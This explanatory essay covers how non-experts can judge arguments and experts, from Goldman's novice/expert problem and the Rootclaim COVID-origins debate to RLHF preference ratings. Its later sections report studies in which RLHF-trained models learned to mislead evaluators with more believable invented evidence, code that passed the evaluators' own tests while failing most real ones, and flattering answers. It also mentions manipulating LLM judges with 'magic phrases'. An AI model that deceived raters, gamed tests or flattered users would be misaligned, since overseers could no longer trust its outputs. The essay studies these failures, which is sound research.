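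This reply is reasonable, but it could make the theory circular. If researchers call an answer demonstrable only when it wins, then "truth wins on demonstrable problems" is true by definition. The stamp problem is ordinary arithmetic, and before the children discussed it, researchers had little reason to think it less demonstrable than the other two.

The people in these groups also shared a goal, whereas contestants want to win. Maciejovsky and Budescu replaced discussion of Wason's puzzle with competitive auctions (*Collective Induction Without Cooperation*, 2007), and people learned as much from the auctions as from ordinary groups. But one of the two main causes they identified for this learning was that bidders saw their payoffs, which gave them some independent evidence of the right answer.

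### Checking and finding

Computer scientists study a more exact version of the same idea. Suppose you want to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051. If you divide by each prime in turn, you will succeed on the 23rd attempt, with 83. If someone tells you that the answer is 83 × 97, you can check it with one multiplication.

The gap widens quickly as numbers grow. In 2020 a team of French and American computer scientists factored a 250-digit number called RSA-250, using about 2,700 years of processor time. Each factor has 125 digits, so checking the answer by the method taught in school takes 125 × 125, or 15,625, multiplications of single digits. A patient person could do this with a pencil, and a laptop does it in a tiny fraction of a second. (Nobody has proved that factoring must be hard, and a fast method may exist.)

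A judge who can check an answer herself, as she can check a number's factors by multiplying them, doesn't need to know anything about the person who gave it. A liar can't give her false factors that pass the check, however well he speaks. But many questions that reach judges don't have answers they can check this way. Judging whether a drug prolongs life requires trial records that most readers have to take on trust. Whether a prison sentence is fair depends partly on values that the two sides may not share. A radiologist may recognise a tumour on a scan but be unable to explain how in terms a layman could check.

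Sometimes only one side of a dispute can demonstrate its answer. If a girder has a deep crack, the first engineer can show the council a photograph of it. The second engineer can't show that there are no deep cracks without going through every girder. His best evidence may be that his opponent searched hard and found none, which is worth something only if she would probably have found one. (Theoretical results on debate between AI systems suggest that two opponents can help a judge even with some questions that have no short proof.)

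*Collective Versus Individual Induction* (Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead, 1991) compared groups of four with four people working separately to find a hidden rule from examples. The groups were as good as the best of the four individuals at avoiding rules that the evidence contradicted, but only as good as the second best at finding the correct rule. This makes sense, because one contrary example refutes a rule, while several rules may fit all the examples so far.

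### When the parties can hide facts but can't fake them

The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), asked what a decision-maker can learn from people who care only about influencing her. In their model, the parties may withhold information but can't falsify it. A sophisticated decision-maker can do well with only one party because she assumes that anything it withholds is unfavourable, as buyers do when a seller won't disclose the quality of his goods. They also showed that a naive decision-maker, who believes what she is shown and doesn't consider what is missing, can reach the right decision if the parties are fully informed and their interests are sufficiently opposed.

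Suppose the bridge has four main girders, one of them cracked, and the council wants to budget £1 million for each cracked girder. A laboratory has issued an unforgeable certificate for each girder. Without a certificate, the council assumes that a girder is as likely to be cracked as sound and budgets £500,000 for it. A taxpayers' association wants the smallest possible budget and a repair firm wants the largest. Both have copies of all four certificates.

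If only the association appears, it shows the three certificates for sound girders and hides the fourth, and the council budgets £0.5 million. If only the repair firm appears, it shows the certificate for the cracked girder, and the council budgets £1 million for that girder and £1.5 million for the other three, £2.5 million in total. If both appear, the council sees all four certificates and budgets £1 million, which is correct. Whenever the budget is too high, the association has a certificate that would lower it, and whenever it is too low, the repair firm has one that would raise it, so the council doesn't have to suspect either of them of hiding anything.

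If the parties can only describe the certificates, the repair firm says all four girders are cracked and the association says all four are sound. They would say the same if three girders were cracked, or none. Their claims therefore have a likelihood ratio of 1, and the council budgets the same £2 million it would have budgeted before hearing anyone.

The result also fails if two repair firms appear but no association does, because neither firm will show that a girder is sound. If the laboratory never tested one of the girders, competition won't reveal its condition. If the certificates consist of ultrasound readings that the council can't interpret, they are no better than descriptions, however hard they are to forge. Milgrom and Roberts assume that the decision-maker can understand what the parties show her, but a judge of a technical argument often can't.

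### Three hard cases

A true conclusion can have a bad argument. A schoolboy who cancels the sixes in 16/64 gets the correct answer, 1/4, by an invalid method. A judge who spots the error should disregard the argument and return to her earlier confidence in the conclusion, or perhaps slightly below it if she thinks a better argument would have turned up by now. But a judge who has to name a winner may well choose the other side. We can learn little about this case from the experiments on groups, because Trouche and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if the person had also justified it properly. One participant excluded for this reason had said that a married person was looking at an unmarried one "Because Patrick isn't married and Linda was looking at him".

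A false proof can convince even experts. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood produced a map on which Kempe's method failed. (Four colours are enough, but nobody proved it until 1976.) Kempe's readers had plenty of time and were experts in the field where correct answers are easiest to demonstrate. Once Heawood had shown them the map, they could see the mistake, and Kempe admitted it.

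Laughlin and Ellis require only that members recognise a correct solution, but a judge must also reject incorrect ones. Computer scientists treat these as separate requirements for a proof checker. The checker is complete if every true claim has a proof that it accepts, and sound if it never accepts a proof of a false claim, so a judge who is convinced by every argument is complete but not sound.

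A correct proof can also be too long for a judge to check reliably. Suppose she checks each step with 99.9 per cent reliability. Her chance of checking a thousand steps without a mistake is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Dividing the proof among several people can save her time, but somebody still has to check that the parts fit together.

In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid greengrocers use to stack oranges. The proof relied on a very large number of computer calculations. The journal he submitted it to appointed twelve referees, who reported after several years that they were 99 per cent certain it was right but could not check all of it. Hales then led a project, finished in 2014, to rewrite the proof so that a computer program could verify every step. Hardly anyone has followed the whole argument, so nearly everyone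 who accepts the result does so because they trust the program and the people who used it.

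## Judging the speaker when the argument is out of reach

It is easy to trust mathematicians about how to stack oranges because they agree with one another. The council's two engineers disagree, so council members who can't follow a calculation about metal fatigue have to decide which engineer to trust.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks when a novice can judge a speaker with good reason. His novice has no opinions on the subject that he would dare to rely on, and can't become an expert before he has to decide. Socrates had already wondered, in Plato's *Charmides*, whether anyone can tell a real doctor from a man who pretends to be one. The philosopher John Hardwig held that a layman who relies on an expert does so blindly, but Goldman thinks the layman may have reasons for his choice. A juror who didn't see a crime can find out whether a witness was there and has good eyesight, and Goldman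 asks whether a novice can run similar checks on experts.

### What a novice can assess

Goldman calls an expert's statement esoteric if it belongs to the field of expertise and the novice can't tell whether it is true. Exoteric statements lie outside the field, and the novice may be able to check them. An esoteric statement can be in plain language. Every council member understands "the crack in the third girder has not grown since 2019", but only someone with the right instruments and records could check it. Any of them could find out whether an engineer works for a haulage company, so that statement is exoteric. Most of the premises in an expert's argument are esoteric, and the novice will also have trouble judging how well they support the conclusion.

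Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that may still help:

1. the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against each other's
2. agreement from other experts
3. appraisals of the two experts by third parties, including degrees and licences
4. the experts' interests and biases
5. their track records

Interests are often the easiest of these to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38 per cent of reports sponsored by non-profit organisations but only 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, since companies may mainly fund studies of drugs that already look promising. Even so, a reader should give more weight to a manufacturer-funded report if its conclusions are unfavourable. Evidence about interests doesn't help if both experts have something to gain,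 and a novice will struggle to notice a bias that a whole profession shares.

### Winning the exchange as a sign of competence

The arguments can help even a novice who can't assess them. Suppose the first engineer offers a rebuttal to every reason the second gives, but he never offers one to hers. The council can't tell whether her rebuttals are sound. But one good explanation of the pattern is that she knows more about the bridge, which would make her more likely to be right. Goldman calls this indirect justification because the council reaches a conclusion about the bridge through a conclusion about the engineers.

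Both steps can fail. The council can tell only that she replied, so an engineer who answers every point with confident nonsense looks as good as one with real answers. The better-informed engineer may also be wrong about this bridge.

Goldman adds, more tentatively, that quick and smooth answers may suggest that an expert has already thought about her opponent's points. But experienced debaters and well-coached witnesses are quick and smooth too. Citing the legal scholar Scott Brewer, he notes that demeanour is an especially poor guide where people can make good money from a convincing manner, as sophists did in ancient Greece and expert witnesses do in adversarial courts.

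Coaching can make fluency a weaker sign of competence. If 80 per cent of competent witnesses speak fluently and only 20 per cent of incompetent ones do, fluency multiplies the odds that a witness is competent by 4. If coaching raises these figures to 90 and 75 per cent, that factor, the likelihood ratio, falls to 1.2. Any sign of credibility, including citations, modest admissions of doubt and impressive job titles, can weaken in the same way once people know that judges look for it.

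### Why a track record is better evidence

Goldman thinks past success may be the novice's best evidence. A novice with no opinions about the subject seems unable to check the expert's earlier answers, but Goldman points out that a statement he can't check at one time (an esoteric statement) can become one he can check later (an exoteric one). His example is a prediction that there will be an eclipse of the Sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. Ordinary people in 2000 could only guess whether this was true, but anyone in the street in Santa Fe on that day will be able to see whether it is. If an astronomer keeps getting such predictions right, ordinary people can conclude that she must have some way of knowing that they lack, even if they don't understand her method.

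Repairs work similarly. A driver who doesn't know why his car won't start can see that it starts after the mechanic replaces a part.

A track record is more convincing if guessing would rarely have produced it. If a thousand people toss coins to answer ten yes-or-no questions, one of them will probably get all ten right and may then claim to be able to predict things. But someone who guesses the day of the year on which an event will happen has about one chance in 49 million of being right three times in a row. Goldman makes the same point about doctors, who choose from tens of thousands of medicines, and about the engineers who landed a spacecraft on the Moon.

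A track record is better evidence than a good performance in debate because a novice can check it against what happened, without following the reasoning or trusting another expert's opinion of it. It is also harder to fake, although an adviser can make many predictions and advertise only those that came true. The council should therefore ask for all of an engineer's past warnings, including the wrong ones.

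Many disputes never allow such a check. If the council closes the bridge, nobody will find out whether a lorry would have brought it down. If the bridge stays open and survives, an engineer who gave it a 20 per cent chance of collapsing may still have been right. The effect of a tax depends on what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe. Some past events left too little evidence to settle how they happened. A dispute about whether a prison sentence is fair doesn't depend on a prediction.

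The council could instead look at how well each engineer predicted crack growth in other bridges. It would then have to assume that someone who is good at those predictions is also good at this one. Such records can also be hard to get. Goldman notes that a juror can't leave the court to look up the expert witnesses' past successes.

### Who chooses the third parties?

Suppose the council asks a professor which engineer is better. It now has to decide whether the professor is competent, which is the problem it started with. If it asks another professor about him, it will have to decide whether she is competent too.

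Goldman answers that the chain can end in a track record. If some engineers have shown their skill by building bridges that stood, we can reasonably expect the people they trained to have some of the same skill, and we can listen when those engineers vouch for others. This works only if somebody at the start of the chain passed a test that outsiders could check, since a college of astrology can also train people and award diplomas. Goldman mentions the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that the expertise of mental health professionals was very doubtful despite their many credentials.

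*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a critique of Goldman, agrees that a layman has little hope of settling the technical question himself, but doubts that trying to choose between the experts will reliably give him a better justified belief.

### When does agreement count?

Suppose an engineer called X says that the bridge is unsafe, and then a second engineer, Y, agrees. Goldman shows that the likelihood ratio for the two opinions together is a product:

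[P(X says unsafe, given unsafe) / P(X says unsafe, given safe)] × [P(Y agrees with X, given unsafe) / P(Y agrees with X, given safe)]

Let the first fraction be 80/40, or 2. The value of Y's opinion then depends on how Y reached it. In the table, the council starts at even odds.

| How Y reached the opinion | Y agrees if X is right | Y agrees if X is wrong | Combined ratio | Council's confidence that the bridge is unsafe |
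| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inspected the bridge separately | 80% | 40% | 4 | 80% |
| Heard X's reasons and looked for mistakes | 90% | 60% | 3 | 75% |
| Copied X | 100% | 100% | 2 | 67% |

Adding a thousand more copyists would leave the council at 67 per cent. Even if Y doesn't always copy X, Y's agreement adds nothing if Y is just as likely to agree when X is wrong as when X is right. So a small group of experts who worked separately may deserve more weight than a large group who all follow one teacher.

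David Coady, in *When experts disagree* (2006), accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea but thinks a dependent opinion can add something. He thinks Goldman's formal argument relies on an illegitimate assumption. Jennifer Lackey later described one way a dependent opinion might help, which Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, explains with a logic exam. Chad copies Beth's answer without working out the problem. If he first satisfied himself that Beth was good at logic, his copying gives an onlooker some evidence that she is.

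Suppose Beth is equally likely to be a strong student who is right 90 per cent of the time or a weak one who is right half the time. Her answer then has a 70 per cent chance of being right. If Chad copies strong students twice as often as weak ones, seeing him copy Beth raises that to 77 per cent. Lackey's point is correct, but it doesn't refute Goldman's formula. If Chad chooses whom to copy with some care, he is more likely to copy Beth's answer if it is right than if it is wrong, so the formula's second fraction is greater than 1. Barnett's own rule gives the same result. He holds that a second opinion adds nothing if one could have been certain beforehand that it would match the first, and nobody could have been certain that Chad would copy Beth.

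People's opinions can also be dependent when nobody has copied anyone. Barnett imagines a woman who tells the sex of chickens by their head movements, and millions of people who tell it by the way chickens strut. Each method is right 90 per cent of the time. When the woman and the millions disagree about a chicken, an onlooker should give each answer about an even chance, because the millions all rely on one method and so count as one opinion. The same may be true of engineers who all use the same formula for metal fatigue.

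### The Rootclaim debate

Nobody can easily check afterwards where COVID-19 came from. The virus may have passed to people from an animal or escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. Saar Wilf, an Israeli entrepreneur, founded Rootclaim, a group that tries to settle disputed questions by multiplying likelihood ratios. The blog post *High Stakes Bet on CoViD's Origins* quotes Rootclaim's pre-debate estimate of an 89 per cent chance of an accidental leak. Wilf offered to bet $100,000 on a debate with anyone who disagreed. Peter Miller, a physics student and programmer who had never debated before, accepted. Rootclaim required both sides to put their stakes into escrow beforehand.

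Scott Alexander, who held the money for a fee of $1,000, described the debate in March 2024 on his newer blog, Astral Codex Ten. In each of the three sessions, both sides argued for an hour and a half and then spent three hours answering questions from the judges and each other. The contestants had agreed on two judges, Will van Treuren, who had a background in bacteriology and immunology, and Eric Stansifer, a mathematician who had worked on viruses. Each received $5,000 for about 100 hours of work, which included checking the contestants' claims. Their backgrounds and the time they spent made them much better placed than Goldman's novice.

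Miller argued that the first confirmed patient was a vendor at a Wuhan market that sold live wild animals. Wilf pointed to a Mr Chen, who had no link to the market and seemed to have fallen ill on 8 December 2019, three days before the vendor. Miller answered that Chen had gone to hospital about his teeth that day and caught COVID there on the 16th. Wilf replied that this account came from a single anonymous interview. The exchange is easy to follow, but few people watching at home could check Chen's medical history.

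Each judge could choose either side or declare a draw, and both chose Miller. Wilf did not change his mind. By the end of the debate, Rootclaim had raised its estimate of the probability of a leak.

Wilf conceded in his closing speech that Miller "probably knows the best in the world on origins at this point". In Goldman's terms, he admitted that Miller had shown greater expertise but denied that this made him right. He thought that Miller's memory and speed had distracted from the larger picture, and wanted any future debate to be in writing. Wilf (2024), in *Rootclaim’s COVID-19 Origins debate results*, also objected that Miller had used extreme odds while his own side avoided them, so judges who couldn't decide between their figures ended up near an average that favoured Miller.

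That would be a fault in a contest, since it would reward whoever exaggerates more. But both judges said they relied mainly on ordinary reasoning and used the calculations as a supplement. Miller's most extreme slide put the odds against a leak at about 5 × 10²⁵ to 1, but Alexander later explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate* that Miller had meant it as a joke at Rootclaim's expense. The calculations weren't demonstrable, since six people who tried one, including the contestants and the judges, got results that spanned 23 orders of magnitude.

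Alexander, who went from even odds to 90 per cent for an animal origin, also drew a complaint from Wilf (2024), who said in *COVID origins debate* that Alexander seemed not to have had enough time to dig into Rootclaim's analysis. Wilf had told him earlier that people could settle the matter only by working through the derivation in that analysis and either accepting it or finding the mistake. Wilf may be right, but a novice can't check the derivation that way.

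An outside observer can learn something from the verdict. Suppose each judge was only twice as likely to choose an animal origin if it was true as if it was false, because Miller was so well prepared. As with engineers X and Y, the two verdicts would take the observer from even odds to 80 per cent if they were independent, but only to 67 per cent if whatever swayed one judge was certain to sway the other. The judges wrote separate decisions but had watched the same performances, so the right figure on these assumptions is somewhere in between. (Before the debate, Miller gave each judge a 20 per cent chance of deciding against him. He put his chance of losing both at 20 per cent squared, or 4 per cent, if the two were uncorrelated.)

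Other opinions add less evidence than they would if each had been formed independently. At about the same time, a group of experienced forecasters put the probability of an animal origin at 75 per cent, but they listed the debate among ten sources they had found especially interesting. The 168 scientists in one survey also favoured an animal origin overall. *Evidence and Echoes* (Kerrissey and Tofel, 2025) describes how reasonable disagreement among scientists in early 2020 quickly gave way to a single dominant account, which makes it harder to know how many of them reached their view separately.

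Later evidence hasn't settled the question. In September 2024, Slashdot's *Scientists Again Link Covid Pandemic Origin to Wuhan Market Animals* reported a new genetic study that favoured the market, though one of the scientists said they could not prove that the animals were infected. Turley (2026), in *This is Going to Surprise Some People*, reports with approval that Ashish Jha, who had coordinated the White House response to COVID-19 under President Biden, said in August 2026 that he now thought a leak more likely. A novice would want to know whether Jha had seen evidence that the others lacked. I expect a careful observer who weighed the debate and these opinions together would favour an animal origin, but with much less confidence than Miller.

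### Handing the decision to an AI

The debate depended on finding two judges both sides would accept. Wilf had agreed to a similar debate about vaccines with the businessman Steve Kirsch, but after a year they were still arguing about who should judge it. Alexander doubts that anyone could find good judges for a debate on whether the Earth is flat, since anyone still undecided would be too strange to trust.

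In July 2026, the economist Robin Hanson proposed LLMs as a different kind of judge in *LLM-judged policy debates*, on Overcoming Bias. He thinks the conventional view of many policies conflicts with details that experts know, and that experts who say so are accused of political bias. LLMs usually repeat the conventional view, but they can also supply most of those details, and Hanson believes people are less likely to accuse them of bias, at least for now.

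In Hanson's draft procedure, two debaters and an LLM each begin by writing a short position on a policy claim, perhaps with a score from 0 to 100. Each debater then submits an analysis of up to about 2,000 words that cites expert sources. The LLM responds with its own analysis and a revised position. After three such rounds, its last position is the verdict. Hanson expects this to force the LLM to notice where expert findings contradict its first answer. He also suggests training it beforehand in a framework that everyone accepts, such as economic efficiency, so that the debaters don't have to argue about the framework too.

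The procedure has several advantages. An LLM can read technical sources that a council member can't. Each debater has a reason to show what the other left out, as the repair firm and the taxpayers' association do. Anyone can see how much the LLM's judgement changed after each argument.

One reader objected that LLMs are too easy to manipulate, so debaters would end up searching for magic phrases. If so, a change in the LLM's score might show only that a debater had found one. The procedure is meant to talk the LLM out of the conventional view, and a skilled debater could do this even when that view is correct.

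Another reader denied that people see LLMs as neutral. All sides already accuse them of bias, he wrote, and nobody can refute the accusation because outsiders can't trace how an LLM reaches its answer. He added that its maker chooses both the training text and the filters. If an LLM replaced a human judge, people would probably have to trust those choices and a process they can't inspect. They would also have to trust the values the LLM uses to judge. An LLM trained to value economic efficiency may give a clear verdict on rent control, but a tenant who cares more about staying in her home has no reason to accept it.

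Even if everyone agreed that the LLM was neutral, it might be no more accurate than a coin toss, which is also neutral. Consulting more copies of the same LLM wouldn't help much, because they would tend to make the same mistakes, like the millions of people who all judge chickens by their strut.

An LLM could, however, build a track record. Researchers could have it judge debates about finished policy trials whose results are still unpublished, then compare its verdicts with the results. A good record would be a better reason to trust it than a reputation for neutrality. But most such trials measure effects over a few years, so an LLM that judged those debates well might still be wrong about a pension reform whose effects take forty years to appear.

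## What human ratings of AI answers measure

In the simplest contest of argument, a person asks a question, two AI models answer it, and she picks the answer she prefers. Neither model sees the other's answer, so neither can point out the other's mistakes. If she asks whether two medicines are safe to take together, she probably doesn't know. If one answer is yes and the other is no, she has little basis for choosing except how the answers read.

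AI companies use choices like hers to train models through RLHF, and public leaderboards use them to rank models. Both usually turn the choices into scores with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

### From choices to scores

If A has score a and B has score b, the Bradley–Terry model assumes that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

A model's chance of winning a vote against another depends only on the difference between their scores, and equal scores give each a 50 per cent chance. A computer looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Leaderboards then rescale the scores to resemble chess ratings. On the scale used by *RSI Arena* (2026), a model with a 100-point lead over another should win 64 per cent of the votes between them.

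A leaderboard gives each model one score, while RLHF scores each answer separately, using a second model (the reward model) that learns to predict people's choices.

The formula doesn't mention truth. An answer's score reflects everything that makes people choose it, including how well it reads.

Suppose raters notice some mistakes, so that a correct answer beats an equally polished wrong one 60 per cent of the time. Suppose also that polish is measured in steps, and that an answer one step more polished beats an equally correct one 60 per cent of the time. Each advantage then multiplies the odds of winning by 1.5, which adds about 0.41 to the answer's score.

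| Extra polish of the wrong answer | Odds that the correct answer wins | Chance that it wins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.5 | 60% |
| One step | 1 | 50% |
| Two steps | 0.67 | 40% |
| Three steps | 0.44 | 31% |

Suppose a company trains a model that gets half its answers right. It is hard to make the model right more often, and training raises the share of right answers only to 55 per cent, which adds 0.02 to the average score. Training also adds three steps of polish to every answer, which is easy and raises the score by another 1.22. About 98 per cent of the improvement therefore comes from polish. The polish alone would make the new version win 77 per cent of comparisons with the old one and put it about 210 points ahead on a leaderboard.

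The raters in this example give a correct answer as much credit as a step of polish, but polish is easier for the model to produce. If the model could easily have learned the right answers, the same raters would have pushed it towards them.

### Did training make wrong answers more convincing?

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in human evaluators. In one task, a model chose one of two answers to a question about a passage and argued for it. The evaluators were 35 people hired through the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They had the passage, which averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but only three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program to solve a problem. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering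 had ten minutes to decide whether the program worked, and could run it on tests they wrote themselves.

The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task and showed evaluators answers from the model before and after RLHF, without saying which was which. They paid evaluators more for correct verdicts. For the passages, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of arguments about such passages and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. They had noticed that evaluators usually wrote only two or three simple tests for the programs, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the collection.

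| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passages, judgments of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of answers that were actually correct barely changed. In the first row, evaluators ended up wrong 58.5 per cent of the time, which is worse than random guessing. They hadn't become lazier, since they used the full three minutes on the passages both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on the programs after it.

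The model invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but its inventions were more believable afterwards. One evaluator cited a set of invented economic statistics as a reason to agree. Before RLHF, the model sometimes started by defending one option and finished by defending the other, which made its errors easier to spot. After RLHF, its programs were harder to read but more likely to pass the evaluators' tests. One passed only 26.8 per cent of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3 per cent for the program written before RLHF. But it passed every test its evaluator wrote, while the earlier program failed the first one.

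When Wen and colleagues rewarded real correctness instead, the model became more accurate, and its wrong answers fooled people much less often.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and found serious problems with the training. In the passage task, the reward model never saw the passage, so it could reward only what sounded plausible. The model in training saw a version of the passage cut off so early that 86 to 88 per cent of the questions were unanswerable. The software also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

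Chandna and colleagues repeated the training that used Chatbot Arena votes, but gave both models the full passage, used a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent; in the original experiment it had stayed near 50. With the newer model and the shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators or retrain the model on the other two rewards.

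*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from the original team. The team says that many companies cut off long texts in training, and that it withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate raters who have no time to check a long article. Some raters do work like that, but the human evaluators in the experiment had the passage, and the published paper didn't mention that the reward model lacked it.

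The two results are fairly consistent. Without the passage, the reward model can't score right answers higher and the model being trained can't learn to give them, so training can only improve persuasiveness. Once both models had the passage, giving right answers became the easier way to earn a high reward. The original study is still good evidence that training can make real people accept more wrong answers, but it provides little evidence about how often ordinary RLHF does so.

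*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also found higher ratings alongside less honest answers. After RLHF, evaluators gave more than 80 per cent of answers the top mark. On one of the paper's three question sets, the model also produced more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements).

### How many mistakes raters catch

In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) asked medical professionals, medical students and AI researchers to look for errors in about 540 chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infections. Other medical experts or fact-checkers then examined the sections on which these raters disagreed with each other or with an LLM judge. An individual rater had caught only about 20 per cent of the errors that this second group confirmed, and all three kinds of rater missed most of them.

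Most of the longer answers that raters had given the highest possible overall mark for accuracy still contained an error in at least one section.

The 20 per cent figure depends on how the researchers compiled the list of errors. Many entries came from the LLM judge, and the second group read its comments before giving a final verdict, so a persuasive but mistaken comment may have led them to report an error that wasn't there. When two medical experts reviewed the same section, they agreed 81 per cent of the time, but mostly because both nearly always found an error. In 12 per cent of their judgments, the experts said they would need to do more research.

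Cecil and Freedman also show that when raters who miss errors supply the answer key, a judge who catches those errors is marked wrong. If the key contained only sections on which the first raters had all agreed, just 2 per cent of the LLM judge's error reports would count as correct. With medical experts' verdicts added to the key, 90 per cent counted as correct.

Annotators can miss factual errors even when they have the source text. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) re-examined 500 summaries that annotators had labelled as consistent with the original text and found that 128 contained factual inconsistencies.

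Some choices may not reflect a settled opinion. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose between AI answers and then explain their choices. In 200 trials, the explanation page secretly presented the rejected answer as the chosen one. Participants failed to notice the swap 91 per cent of the time. One participant had picked a reasonable account of why people call Lucifer the morning star. When shown the other answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

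This makes a rater's explanation weak evidence of why she chose an answer. The first choices weren't necessarily random, because people may choose sensibly and then forget the details.

On questions of value, raters may have no stable preference to record. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent annotators from data about harmful content, which changed the majority verdict for 18.6 per cent of the prompts.

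### Length, layout and flattery

If raters miss most errors, other features of an answer can have more influence on the vote. The French government runs an arena called Compar:IA, where people compare two anonymous models and vote. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) studied about 137,000 of these votes. They added measures of style to the Bradley–Terry formula to see which features win votes after accounting for which model wrote each answer.

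Answers that used more bold type by one standard deviation, a typical difference, had 19 per cent higher odds of winning, enough to turn an even contest into 54 to 46. Adjusting for length and language as well reduced the figure to 11 per cent. A more varied vocabulary was associated with 17 per cent higher odds, and greater length with 8 per cent. The order of the two answers made no detectable difference.

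These are associations, and some may reflect real differences in quality. A longer answer may be more complete, and a writer who knows her subject may use a wider vocabulary. But a reward model can also favour longer answers when the votes carry no information. Wu trained reward models on preference data after reversing a random half of the choices, which left nothing to learn about which answers people preferred. One of the models still tended to give longer answers higher scores.

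People also reward agreement. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) reports that Sharma and colleagues found, in existing preference data, that answers matching a user's views were more likely to win. It also summarises a mathematical analysis of when training makes a model more agreeable. Roughly, this happens if, among the answers the model would already give, those that endorse the user's opinion tend to score higher. A slight tendency is enough, because training can apply it to every answer. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) mentions that in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its model GPT-4o too flattering to be reliable.

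The evidence on confident wording is older. Wen and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which raters approved of flawed answers that sounded assertive.

Companies often check raters by seeing whether they agree with one another, but this can't reveal a bias they share. If they all prefer flattery, or are all tired and skim, they will agree very well.

### What leaderboards correct for

Chatbot Arena ranks models with a version of the Bradley–Terry score, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). In 2024, Chatbot Arena introduced style control, which estimates what people would prefer if every model wrote in the same style. Style control has been the default view since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena*. RSI Arena also adjusts its own ratings for the length of an answer and the number of headers, list items and bold passages.

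Such adjustments can change a model's rank considerably. In the French data, correcting for formatting alone dropped a model from the French company Mistral from 3rd place to 24th and raised OpenAI's GPT-5.3 from 45th to 27th. Correcting for length and language as well moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. But Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with outside tests of ability and found no evidence that the corrected ranking was a better measure. Removing the effect of length may also remove credit for being thorough. The researchers recommend publishing both rankings.

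Neither correction addresses the main problem. Counting headers and bold passages doesn't show whether an answer is true, how confident it sounds or whether it flatters the reader. If people vote for a model's wrong answers because they hoped to hear them, those votes still count towards its score.

A single score can also mislead about small improvements. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, examined 1.8 million votes and found that votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the Bradley–Terry scores predicted. They attribute this to people comparing near-copies on the few details that differ. If a new version makes the same factual mistakes as the old one, votes between them will depend on something else, possibly the layout.

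### Showing raters the mistakes

A rater who overlooks an error may still recognise it when somebody points it out. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to write critiques of summaries. People who saw the critiques found about 50 per cent more flaws than people who did not. Some of the summaries were written by people to mislead, which Wen and colleagues single out as a strength because most later research on helping raters has not tested subtle, misleading errors.

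In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a critic model to find bugs in computer code. Its training examples were bugs that contractors had inserted into programs and described. On naturally occurring bugs, people preferred the model's critiques to those of human reviewers 63 per cent of the time. The critic also found more bugs than the paid reviewers, but it sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist. Reviewers who worked with it caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

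Invented faults matter most when real ones are rare. Suppose one answer in ten contains a fault, and a critic points out 80 per cent of real faults but also invents a fault in 30 per cent of sound answers. Out of 1,000 answers, it will flag about 80 faulty ones and 270 sound ones, so only 23 per cent of its complaints will be justified. This hardly matters to a rater who can check each complaint, because she can dismiss the false ones and keep the 80 real faults she might have missed. A rater who can't check them has to either reject 270 good answers or ignore the critic.

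In the medical study, the experts first judged a section without comments, then read those from the earlier raters and the LLM judge. In some cases they found an error only after reading the comments. They may have recognised a mistake they had overlooked, or they may have accepted a confident comment that was wrong. Cecil and Freedman warn of the second possibility.

### Replacing the rater with an LLM

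In the medical study, the LLM judge did much better than individual raters, catching 71 to 80 per cent of the confirmed errors, though the list of errors favours the judge because it found many of them itself. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) describes early research which found that GPT-4 agreed with people's preferences about as often as people agreed with one another. This made LLMs look like good substitutes for raters, but a judge that perfectly reproduced the raters' preferences would also reproduce their mistakes.

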